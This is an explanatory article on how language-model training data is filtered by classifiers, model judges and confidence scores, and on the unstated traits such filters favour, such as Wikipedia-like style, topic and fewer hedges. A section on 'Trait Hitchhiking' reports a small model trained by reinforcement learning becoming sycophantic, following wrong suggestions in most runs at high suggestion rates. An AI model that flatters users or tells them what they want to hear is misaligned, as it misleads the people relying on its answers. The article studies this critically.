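# What quality filters select for when language models curate their own training data

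## How do models choose their own training data, and how does the choice shape them?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting it. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, then put it through six rounds of post-training on text written mostly by models.

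Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, holds around 250 billion pages, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). That is too many for people to sort by hand, so developers use quality filters, which are procedures that score texts and keep only some of them for training. Albalak and colleagues divide each filter into a utility function, which gives each text a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses the number to decide whether to keep the text, drop it or repeat it. The same scores can therefore produce different datasets, depending on where the developer sets the cut-off.

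### Where models select text

Developers usually run web text through a quality classifier early on, a small model that scores documents so that only the top share enters pretraining. In the older method, they train the classifier to distinguish a reference set of texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from ordinary web pages. A page scores highly when it resembles the reference set. According to Albalak and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers filtered Common Crawl this way in 2020. They also added randomness to the selection so that some low-scoring pages got through, since no reference set contains every kind of good text.

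A newer method replaces the reference set with another model's ratings. For Llama 3, Meta described its quality requirements to the chat version of Llama 2 and had it judge whether sample web documents met them. A much smaller model was then trained to reproduce those judgments across the whole corpus with less compute. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reports that two prominent open datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, also rely on model-based filtering. Some developers compare documents within topics instead of applying one cut-off to everything. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open model of that name, describes dividing a pool of 8 trillion tokens into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, so a page on politics is ranked against other pages on politics and not against physics lectures.

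Perplexity filters score text by how predictable it is, not by how closely it resembles labelled examples. Perplexity measures how poorly a given model predicts a text. If the model assigns each successive token a typical probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. In the version that Albalak and colleagues describe, developers train a simple word-sequence model on Wikipedia, run it over web paragraphs and treat low perplexity as a sign of quality, assuming that predictable text is close to the reference domain. Text can also have high perplexity because it covers an unusual subject or uses a dialect that Wikipedia seldom contains.

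In post-training, the candidates are mostly answers to prompts. The scorer is often a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares texts, or a reward model, which learns from preference data to give an answer a single score. Meta's developers typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from their latest model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They also used a Llama 3 checkpoint (a saved state of the model during development) to rate examples for accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two scorers' ratings often conflicted, and Meta kept an example if either scorer rated it high, even if the other rated it low.

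The remaining filters score each example by how confident a model is in it, so they need no separate judgment of quality. Developers can sample many answers to one question and keep those that agree with the majority, or keep the answers to which a model assigns the highest probability. The reasoning is that answers a model reaches repeatedly, or with high probability, are more often right. *GRAM-R²* (2025) applies this to training a reward model, keeping only the labels in which the model was most confident. Performance peaked at 500,000 examples a round. Keeping 300,000 gave the model too little to learn from, and keeping 700,000 let in too many doubtful labels.

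However, a filter that keeps the answers a model is most confident in can discard better training examples, even when all the answers are correct. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) sampled 30 solutions to each problem in a mathematics training set and measured how confident a separate model was in each correct one. It then trained a weaker model on the solutions with either the highest or the lowest confidence. The low-confidence set produced significantly better results, whichever of the three models was used to measure confidence.

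### How much of this is self-curation?

Yang and colleagues use "self-improvement" broadly, for any process that runs without continuous human supervision, even when separate teacher or reward models take part. It is also useful to ask, more narrowly, how closely the scorer is related to the model that will learn from the selected text.

The model that selects the data can also be the model that trains on it. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a model for images and text that trains for a while, selects from a pool of 128 million web samples, and trains again, with no other pretrained model involved. Its final selection was about as useful as one made by a strong pretrained model. In self-rewarding, a model scores its own outputs using its own judgement or confidence. In the version in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*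 (2026), the model writes an answer, rates it from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and trains on the rated result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a translation system in which one model alternates between writing and judging.

In some cases an earlier version of the model chooses the data, which is a step further from self-selection. Llama 2 chose web pages for Llama 3, and earlier versions of Llama 3 judged code for later ones. In the cases furthest from self-selection, a different and often stronger model does the scoring. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, normally uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as its judge. *DRACO* also tested the model in training on the same judging requests and found that it did one of the judge's three jobs well. The paper notes that its figures measure agreement with GPT-5.4, not correctness.

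An outside verifier checks training data against something other than a model's opinion. A unit test, for example, runs code and compares the output with the expected one, and the answer to a mathematics problem can sometimes be compared with a known answer. Meta found that training its largest model on code the model had generated did not help and could make it worse. The developers then ran the code through a parser, a style checker and unit tests, which they called a source of truth, and kept only dialogues that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them after seeing the error messages.

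*Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) makes the general argument for such checks. It argues that a model that generates its own training data has no built-in way to tell good data from bad, and that adding a second model as a checker does not solve the problem, since the two can come to reward each other's errors. Meta's experience fits this argument. The image-and-text study suggests otherwise, though its model chose among samples from the web, so the material still came from outside.

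Verifiers and judges can also overlap. In Meta's pipeline, the model wrote both the code and the unit tests, and it could change either after a failure. Other developers deliberately combine the two kinds of check. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding model ranks its own attempts only after they have passed all the tests. Its rankings agreed moderately well with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5 (an F1 score of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), but late in training the agreement declined somewhat.

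| Procedure | Source of the score | Relation to the model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to a reference set, or another model's ratings | Usually a different model; an earlier generation for Llama 3 |
| Perplexity filter | Predictability of the text | A separate small model, or the model itself |
| Model judge or reward model | A score or comparison of answers | The same model, an earlier version or an outside model |
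| Confidence or majority vote | Probability of an answer, or agreement among samples | Usually the same model |
| Outside verifier | Test results or a known answer | Independent, unless the model writes the tests |

### Implicit values, honesty and calibration

Each of these filters has a stated criterion, such as educational value or correctness. An implicit value is a trait that a filter's decisions favour but its stated criterion does not name. For example, Meta's code filter favoured easy prompts, although easiness was not one of its criteria. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each sample one point for correct code and one for good style, and the developers kept only samples with both points. Benchmark results fell. The filter had removed a disproportionate number of the hardest prompts, because answers to hard prompts more often contain a flaw.

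The case also shows the difference between three findings that are easy to confuse. A scorer may be biased, for example by giving lower marks to answers on hard problems. That bias may change which data are selected, depending on the cut-off and on what else is in the pool. The change in the data may then change the model trained on them. Many studies establish only the scorer's bias, but Meta observed all three here and repaired the damage by revising answers to the most challenging prompts until they met the judge's standard.

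The traits that matter for honesty are subtler than easiness. Honesty is how well a model's assertions match what it has grounds to assert. An answer can be wrong but honest if the model expresses justified doubt, or correct but dishonest if the model presents a lucky guess as settled fact. Two important traits of text here are hedges, which are words that express doubt, such as "I think" or "I am not sure", and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

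Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated or measured, and how often its answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three places to look for confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, a percentage it states on request, and behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer. These can differ, so a model with sound internal probabilities may still write in a uniformly certain tone, and readers see only the text.

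Two standard measures recur in the research. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Zero is the best possible value. Discrimination, usually reported as AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

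Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. It gets four of the first group right and two of the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points, and because the groups are the same size, ECE is the average, 0.15. AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or about 0.71. The table shows what happens if the answers stay the same and only the stated confidence changes.

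| Stated confidence on the same ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 80% on five, 50% on five | 60% | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 90% on all ten | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |

Lowering every stated confidence by ten points improves ECE but does not change AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. Stating 60% every time produces a perfect ECE but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Relying on either measure alone is therefore risky. Accuracy is the same in all four rows.

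### The arithmetic of selection

A short piece of algebra connects a filter's decisions to the traits of the text that survives. Give every text in the pool a trait value *t* (for a hedge, 1 if present and 0 if absent) and a keep probability *w*. The average trait value among kept texts is the mean of *t* × *w* divided by the mean of *w*. Subtract the original average and the result is the selection identity:

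change in the trait's mean = Cov(*t*, *w*) ÷ mean of *w*

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when texts with more of the trait are more likely to be kept and negative when they are less likely to be. This expression is the selection term of the Price equation in evolutionary biology. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives it in the same form, with fitness in place of keep probability, and stresses that the covariance alone determines the amount of selection, so endlessly many patterns of survival can produce the same amount. The developer's purpose therefore does not enter the calculation. A filter can remove hedges without referring to hedging, as long as hedged texts are kept less often for whatever reason.

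If 30% of 1,000 answers contain a hedge, and a filter keeps hedged answers 20% of the time and all others 40% of the time, the mean keep probability is 0.34. The covariance between hedging and keep probability is 0.06 − (0.30 × 0.34) = −0.042, and dividing by 0.34 gives a change of about −12.4 percentage points. The share of hedged answers therefore falls from 30% to 17.6% in one round. Only the ratio of the two keep rates affects this result, so a much stricter filter that kept 2% of hedged answers and 4% of the others would produce the same shift.

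Now suppose the hedges were informative, with hedged answers right 50% of the time and unhedged ones 80%.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 340 |
| Hedged answers | 300 (30%) | 60 (17.6%) |
| Right answers | 710 (71%) | 254 (about 75%) |
| Wrong answers | 290 | 86 |
| Wrong answers that carry a hedge | 150 (52%) | 30 (35%) |

Filtering raises accuracy, the usual measure of success, by almost four points. But it also reduces the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge, from a little over half to about a third. If a hedge is treated as low confidence and its absence as high confidence, AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.62.

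An accuracy check misses the loss because it records only whether each answer is right, not how the answer expresses doubt. In this example, the same decisions that remove hedges also raise the score. The arithmetic can't establish how this affects the next model, but one simple possibility is that the model picks up the new rate of hedging and learns no new facts. On the original 1,000 questions, it would then answer about 124 of the formerly hedged questions without hedging, and its unhedged answers would be right 75.5% of the time instead of 80%. It would still get 710 questions right, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no change.

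Developers rarely publish the figures that would reveal such a shift. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the review as illustrative rather than complete. They also point out that data filtering often selects examples by confidence without anyone having checked whether that confidence is reliable.

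The same algebra applies to reinforcement learning, where a developer rewards some outputs and the model comes to produce them more often. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the ratio of each output's probability after a training step to its probability before. These ratios average to one, so the covariance doesn't need to be divided by their average. The paper's equation has a second term, for traits whose value in a given text changes during the update. This term is zero for a filter that leaves texts unchanged, but not for a pipeline that rewrites them, as Meta's did with difficult coding examples.

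Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. In the main conditions, each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up ignoring them. At higher rates, the outcome varied between runs. The model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final test in one of three runs at 50%, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. The covariance calculation matched the measured change to within 0.016.

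The reward came from the strictest kind of outside verification, a check against a known correct answer, but sycophancy still increased. Following the suggestion had correlated with being right, so it became more common. The experiment used one very small model with three runs per condition, and the uneven results suggest that chance early in training plays a part. Still, it shows that selecting by a correct criterion can also reinforce unwanted traits that correlate with it.

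### How an unstated trait gets in

Covariance between a trait and survival through the filter has three common causes: the examples or rubric that define quality, a feature the classifier learns as a shortcut, and the judge model's own preferences.

Training examples have other properties besides the one developers choose them for. Wikipedia articles are edited and mostly reliable, but they are also impersonal, formal and arranged under headings, and a classifier that learns from them is not told to ignore those traits. Albalak and colleagues write that quality filtering carries "an implied judgment of preferred values". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the definition of quality filters as an example of how developers' values enter a model without anyone stating them.

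A written rubric makes the criterion more explicit but still leaves gaps. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) has an AI system curate pretraining text, with instructions to look for text that is natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. It explains "accurate" as factually sound and logically complete, so a careful page that leaves a question open could lose marks for completeness. Nobody appears to have tested this rubric for that effect, but nothing in it would prevent it.

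A small classifier can learn a shortcut because it picks up whatever feature best predicts the labels, and that feature may be a text's style instead of its substance. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three classifiers of educational value all scored the rewritten versions higher on average. At the usual cut-off of 3 out of 5, the change of style alone moved roughly 5 to 7% of documents from rejected to accepted. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting is imperfect, and some of the rewritten pages may have become clearer. They measured scores and filtering decisions but did not train a model on the filtered data.

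Even with a sound rubric, a model judge can slant its ratings toward its own taste. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that biases may grow when one model both writes and judges. Using a different model as the judge does not remove the problem, since that model has its own tastes. *propella-1* (2026) released model-written quality labels for more than three billion documents and checked them against labels from Google's Gemini-3-Pro rather than from human readers. The paper acknowledges that this ties its evaluation to one model's judgements, and that model judges tend to favour text resembling their own. It had not yet tested whether filtering with the labels improves a trained model.

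In practice the three causes often act together. A classifier trained on another model's ratings inherits the rater's biases along with the rubric, and it may add shortcuts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked human annotators to score 100 documents using the rating model's rubric. The human scores were 0.77 points lower on average, on a scale of 0 to 5, which suggests that much of the error came from the rating model rather than the small classifier that imitated it. The researchers had chosen documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary web pages may well be smaller.

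## What do pretraining quality classifiers select for?

The open datasets FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each use one of the two main kinds of quality classifier. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts how a larger model would rate a text, and DCLM's measures how closely a text resembles a reference set. Both classifiers are public, so other researchers have been able to test what they select for.

### FineWeb-Edu: imitating a model's ratings

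FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text from the company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), who describe both datasets in *The FineWeb Datasets*, asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to rate 460,000 randomly sampled pages for educational value. Under their rubric, a page collects up to five points:

- one for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements;
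- another for touching on matters relevant to education, even if the page is superficial or disorganised;
- a third for being coherent and introducing key concepts from school curricula;
- a fourth for resembling a textbook chapter or tutorial, in a clear and consistent style with little irrelevant material;
- a fifth for outstanding teaching value, with detailed reasoning, easy-to-follow writing and nothing too complex for a schoolchild.

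The developers aimed the rubric at school-level knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as scientific abstracts.

As Meta had done for Llama 3, the developers then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression predicts Llama's rating from those numbers. The developers fitted the regression to 410,000 ratings and kept the other 50,000 for testing. They then scored all of FineWeb, rounded each score to a whole number and kept the pages with 3 or more. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of the collection. On the test pages, the classifier's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%. That score measures agreement with Llama, so a classifier that reproduces Llama's biases scores higher.

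The rubric has no criterion for accuracy. A clear, well-organised lesson whose central claim is false could get the top score, unless Llama detected the error and treated it as an educational flaw. Other developers do include accuracy, and *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a rubric that covers factual reliability and the use of credible sources. *Gaperon* also reports training a small classifier to reproduce the ratings, which matched the labels of low, medium and high quality with an F1 score of about 75%. But a small classifier can't look anything up, so at best it can learn what kind of writing tends to appear on pages that the larger model rated as reliable.

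### DCLM: resembling a reference set

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) trained fastText, a simple and very fast text classifier, on 400,000 documents, without using a model to rate web pages. Half the documents were random web pages that had passed some basic cleaning, which served as negative examples. The other half, the reference set, came in equal parts from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers for training AI assistants, and ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example paired a question with its highest-voted answer, or with the longest of the tied answers if there was a tie.

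The classifier scores a page using only the words and pairs of adjacent words it contains. The score is the estimated probability that the page belongs to the reference set, and the developers kept the 10% of pages that scored highest. Half of the classifier's examples of good text are model-written, so language models shape this filter too. Reddit users' votes, and in a few cases the length of an answer, also affect what counts as quality.

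The developers tried several other reference sets with the same classifier and cut-off, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on each resulting selection of data. In the table, Core is the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Reference set | Core | MMLU |
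|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit alone | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Changing only the reference set changes the Core score by more than six points. Using answers to questions as the reference set led to higher scores than using encyclopedia articles, at least on Core, which consists largely of questions.

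The developers also tried to keep the classifier from learning shortcuts. Because 90% of Wikipedia articles have a "See Also" or "References" heading, they deleted both headings before training. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned to recognize Wikipedia by these headings and little else.

A separate comparison tested other kinds of filter using 1-billion-parameter models. Prompting a language model to judge whether each page was suitable for pretraining raised Core from 27.5 to 28.6. The fastText classifier raised it to 30.2, using far less compute.

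### Perplexity filters and QuRating

Perplexity filters have a mixed record. In the same comparison, DCLM scored pages with a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and kept those the model found most predictable. This raised Core to 29.0, which was better than no filter but worse than fastText. In *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), choosing the most predictable text did worse than choosing at random. Models averaged 44.9% on ten tasks when trained on random text, 41.7% on the most predictable text and 43.5% on the least predictable. The two studies used different pools and scoring models, so both results can be right. Wettig and colleagues point out that low perplexity also favours simple and repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

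*QuRating* mainly tests a different approach, in which GPT-3.5 judges which of two texts has the better writing style, which contains more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which requires more expertise to understand. The researchers trained a rating model on 250,000 comparisons per criterion and used each set of ratings to select training data. They sampled texts at random but gave higher-rated ones better odds, because taking only the top-rated texts produced uneven results across tasks.

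Selecting for educational value raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.8 points, about as much as training on 50% more randomly selected text. Selecting for facts and trivia added 1.3 points, for required expertise 1.1, and for writing style only 0.1. But the facts criterion favours texts with many specific facts, whether or not they are true, and some texts rated highly for educational value were merely about schools and universities and taught nothing.

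### Why the score is a ratio

It is natural to assume that a classifier like DCLM's selects the pages most typical of its reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show why it does not. Write *p*ref(*x*) for the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set, and *p*web(*x*) for the probability of drawing it from ordinary web text. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each, Bayes' rule gives the score that a perfect classifier would assign:

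score(*x*) = *p*ref(*x*) ÷ [*p*ref(*x*) + *p*web(*x*)]

Now divide the top and bottom by *p*web(*x*), and write *r* for the ratio *p*ref(*x*) ÷ *p*web(*x*):

score(*x*) = *r* ÷ (*r* + 1)

This expression rises whenever *r* rises, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. Unequal numbers of examples multiply *r* by a constant, which leaves the order unchanged. A page can therefore score well by being common in the reference set or rare on the web.

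Suppose document A is a short biography of a politician and document B is a worked chemistry problem. The probabilities here are invented, and real ones would be far smaller, but only the ratios matter.

| | Probability in reference set | Probability in web text | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short biography | 8 in a million | 4 in a million | 2 | 0.67 |
| B: worked problem | 2 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 20 | 0.95 |

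Document A is four times more typical of the reference set than document B, but the classifier scores B much higher because B is 40 times rarer on the web. A filter that ranked pages only by their probability in the reference set would put A first. Perplexity filters are closer to this, because they use a single model's predictions without comparing the page with ordinary web text.

The ratio also shows how a filter could remove expressions of doubt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of web pages contain a phrase such as "I'm not sure", but only 2% of reference texts do. If nothing else about the pages differs, the phrase multiplies *r* by 0.2. A page with a ratio of 3 and a score of 0.75 would drop to a ratio of 0.6 and a score of 0.38, whether or not the doubt was justified. A reference set of careful scientific discussion could produce the opposite effect. The direction depends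 on how often hedges appear in the reference set compared with the web, which developers could easily count.

The derivation doesn't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu, because its classifier predicts a rating and has no reference set. But the logic is similar if we treat the pages that Llama rated 3 or higher as the reference set and the rest as the web. A feature then raises a page's score if it is more common among the highly rated pages than among the rest, whether or not the rubric mentions it.

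### Better benchmark scores, worse resemblance

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this account by training models with 350 million parameters on subsets of a large web dataset. They used five reference sets and varied how much of the dataset they kept. For most reference sets, stricter filtering improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science questions. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised.

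The researchers then measured each model's loss on the reference set, which is how poorly the model predicts that text. For four of the five sets, the loss fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. It should have kept falling if filtering brought the training data closer to the reference set. Models trained with the strictest filters based on OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions and model-written answers, and on KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text, predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole pool. Both measures kept improving only when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself.

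To find out why, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring one. The filter had in effect selected for the part of its own reference set least like ordinary web text. The researchers conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text and less by imitating good text.

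A comparison with importance sampling supports this. Importance sampling aims to match the whole reference set, without favouring the parts that are rare on the web. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on data chosen by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but scored worse on ARC-Easy.

The paper claims that filtered web text can be better training data than the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web pool and treated that selection as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with this larger set as its reference, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% reached 53.8%. Because the larger reference set was also filtered web text, the experiment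 shows that filtering again, more strictly, can improve on a first selection, but not that filtered web text beats carefully curated text.

The same study gives reasons to doubt that the scores measure quality in a general sense. If they did, training on higher-scoring text should also help a model with lower-scoring text, since cleaner examples are easier to learn from. The researchers saw roughly this pattern when they made text worse by shuffling the tokens in some of the documents, but not when they used the classifier's scores. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on middle-scoring pages predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%. This may be because the middle-scoring pages are more varied.

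### A shortcut based on length

OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier trained on them also had an unintended bias toward short pages, and the pages it selected were shorter. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have this bias. A quality classifier can therefore favor either shorter or longer pages, depending on how its reference texts compare in length with web pages.

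The researchers tried to remove the shortcut, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of how. According to the text, they retrained the classifier on OpenOrca examples above a minimum length. According to a figure caption, they removed long documents from OpenOrca, and the bias disappeared only when they also selected shorter web pages as negative examples. If the caption is right, they had to make the reference and negative sets similar in length, which would fit the derivation, since the score depends on the contrast between the two sets.

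Length is also unusually easy to check. The researchers note that unwanted features are hard to find among everything a classifier has learned. A preference for a confident tone, for example, would not show up in a word count, so someone would have to look for it.

### Style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz measured how much rewriting a page in a Wikipedia-like style can raise its score. They tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from NVIDIA, which predict the ratings that the models Mixtral and Nemotron would give.

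| Classifier | Mean score, original pages | Mean score, rewritten pages | Pages lifted over the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, while the body gives 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of its pool, although the 9% is a share of tokens and the others are shares of pages. At the stricter threshold of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier when the originals had not. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers checked, from science to books and literature.

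However, the three classifiers are not independent, because they all use the same embedding model and were trained on ratings of the same 460,000 pages. FineWeb-Edu's rubric also explicitly rewards coherence and a clear, consistent style, and penalises advertisements and disorganised writing. Turning a messy page into an encyclopedia entry probably improves it on all of these criteria, so part of the increase may be what the rubric intended. The rest is the implicit value, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

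The human annotators' lower scores, described earlier, suggest that some of the problem starts with the rating model, before the small classifier learns from that model's ratings.

There is also some evidence that Wikipedia-style text is more useful for training. In *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA rewrote low-scoring web pages in this style and trained 8-billion-parameter models on the original and rewritten versions. Rewriting raised average benchmark accuracy from 52.5% to 54.0%. A classifier that favours this style may therefore be selecting for something that helps models learn, or at least helps them score higher on benchmarks.

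But the score on MMLU, the benchmark that depends most on factual knowledge, fell from 48.2% to 47.1%. Su and colleagues suggest that rewriting may have introduced some misinformation, but they did not check whether the rewritten pages were accurate. A classifier that rewards text for being written like an encyclopedia would have trouble catching such errors, because the rewritten pages are written that way too.

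### Topic and format

Much of what quality classifiers select for is subject and genre. For *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They recorded how FineWeb-Edu's classifier changed the proportions of each, then copied those proportions while picking pages at random within each category, ignoring the quality scores. They did the same for DCLM and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection.

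| Training data | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Web pool before quality filtering | 51.6% | – |
| Selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2% | 100% |
| Random pages in FineWeb-Edu's topic and format mix | 53.8% | 84% |
| Selected by DCLM's classifier | 55.1% | 100% |
| Random pages in DCLM's topic and format mix | 52.8% | 35% |

Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's classifier came from choosing more pages on subjects like science, health and history, and more knowledge articles and academic writing. Copying only the topics recovered just 29% of the average gain, and copying only the formats recovered just 33%. The gain from DCLM's classifier depended much more on which pages it chose within each category. These percentages are rough because the gains are only a few points and the models are small, but the difference between the two filters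 is large.

The classifier's preferences within categories contributed only about a sixth of the benchmark gain, but they caused most of the shift away from ordinary web text. A model trained on the original pool had a perplexity of 12.1 on held-out web text. Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of categories raised this to 12.9, and using the classifier itself raised it to 14.7. Preferences for style or tone would operate within categories, so they could change the data substantially with almost no effect on average accuracy.

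Some of the shift reaches the trained model. Penedo and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they trained on FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted scientific papers better, with a perplexity of 23.4 against 32.3, even though the developers had tried to steer the rating model away from such technical writing. It was worse at predicting Reddit posts (29.9 against 23.8) and Wikipedia articles about the arts and entertainment (19.0 against 13.7). The classifier's preference for Wikipedia's style evidently did not make up for the entertainment pages it had removed. Changes in topic and format also affect whose writing survives, since people in different regions and occupations write about different things.

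The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers mostly select different pages. Su and colleagues ran both on one snapshot of Common Crawl, and at least one of them rated 11.4 million documents as high quality. The classifiers agreed on only 10.1% of these. FineWeb-Edu's alone selected 35.4%, and DCLM's alone selected 54.4%. Two filters that selected pages independently at similar rates would agree on roughly 5%.

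The two classifiers also differ in which websites they select most from. Only 368 sites appear in both classifiers' lists of the 1,000 sites with the most selected pages. Dictionaries and encyclopedias such as Britannica rank high on FineWeb-Edu's list. DCLM's list has more blogs, news and entertainment, including LiveJournal, the film database IMDb and a large archive of fan fiction.

### What the benchmark gains show

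The main defence of these filters is that models trained on the filtered data score higher on benchmarks. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a model's MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and its score on the full ARC test from 46% to 57%. DCLM found that datasets that produced better models at small scale usually did so at larger scale too, up to 7 billion parameters. DCLM also tested whether leaked test questions explained the gains, by deleting text from the selected pages that matched questions in MMLU or HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and then training another model. Scores on both tests rose slightly, so leaked questions do not explain the gains.

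The selected pages also tend to look better to a human reader. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that, on inspection, the 25 highest-scoring samples from several classifiers were well structured and rich in knowledge, while the 25 lowest-scoring were poorly written or uninformative. This is good evidence that the filters remove rubbish, but weaker evidence about pages near the cut-off, where style is more likely to determine whether a page is kept. It is also unclear to what extent larger models need rubbish removed, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text.

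Still, a benchmark gain shows only that a filter favours text that helps with that benchmark. FineWeb-Edu's rubric describes material for teaching schoolchildren, and ARC consists of school science questions, so the large gain on ARC is unsurprising. But *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al.) found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier did slightly worse than random selection on HellaSwag, at 56.0% against 57.5%.

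The same study estimated which mix of pages would be best for each test. For MMLU, the best mix contained much more science, history and academic writing. For HellaSwag, it contained more pages on hobbies, fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials. A page of knitting instructions could therefore be high-quality data for HellaSwag but low-quality data for MMLU.

Classifiers with very different standards for good writing can produce models with similar benchmark scores. Su and colleagues trained one model on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier and another on pages chosen by DCLM's. Although the two classifiers agree on few pages, the models averaged 59.0% and 58.4% across nine benchmarks.

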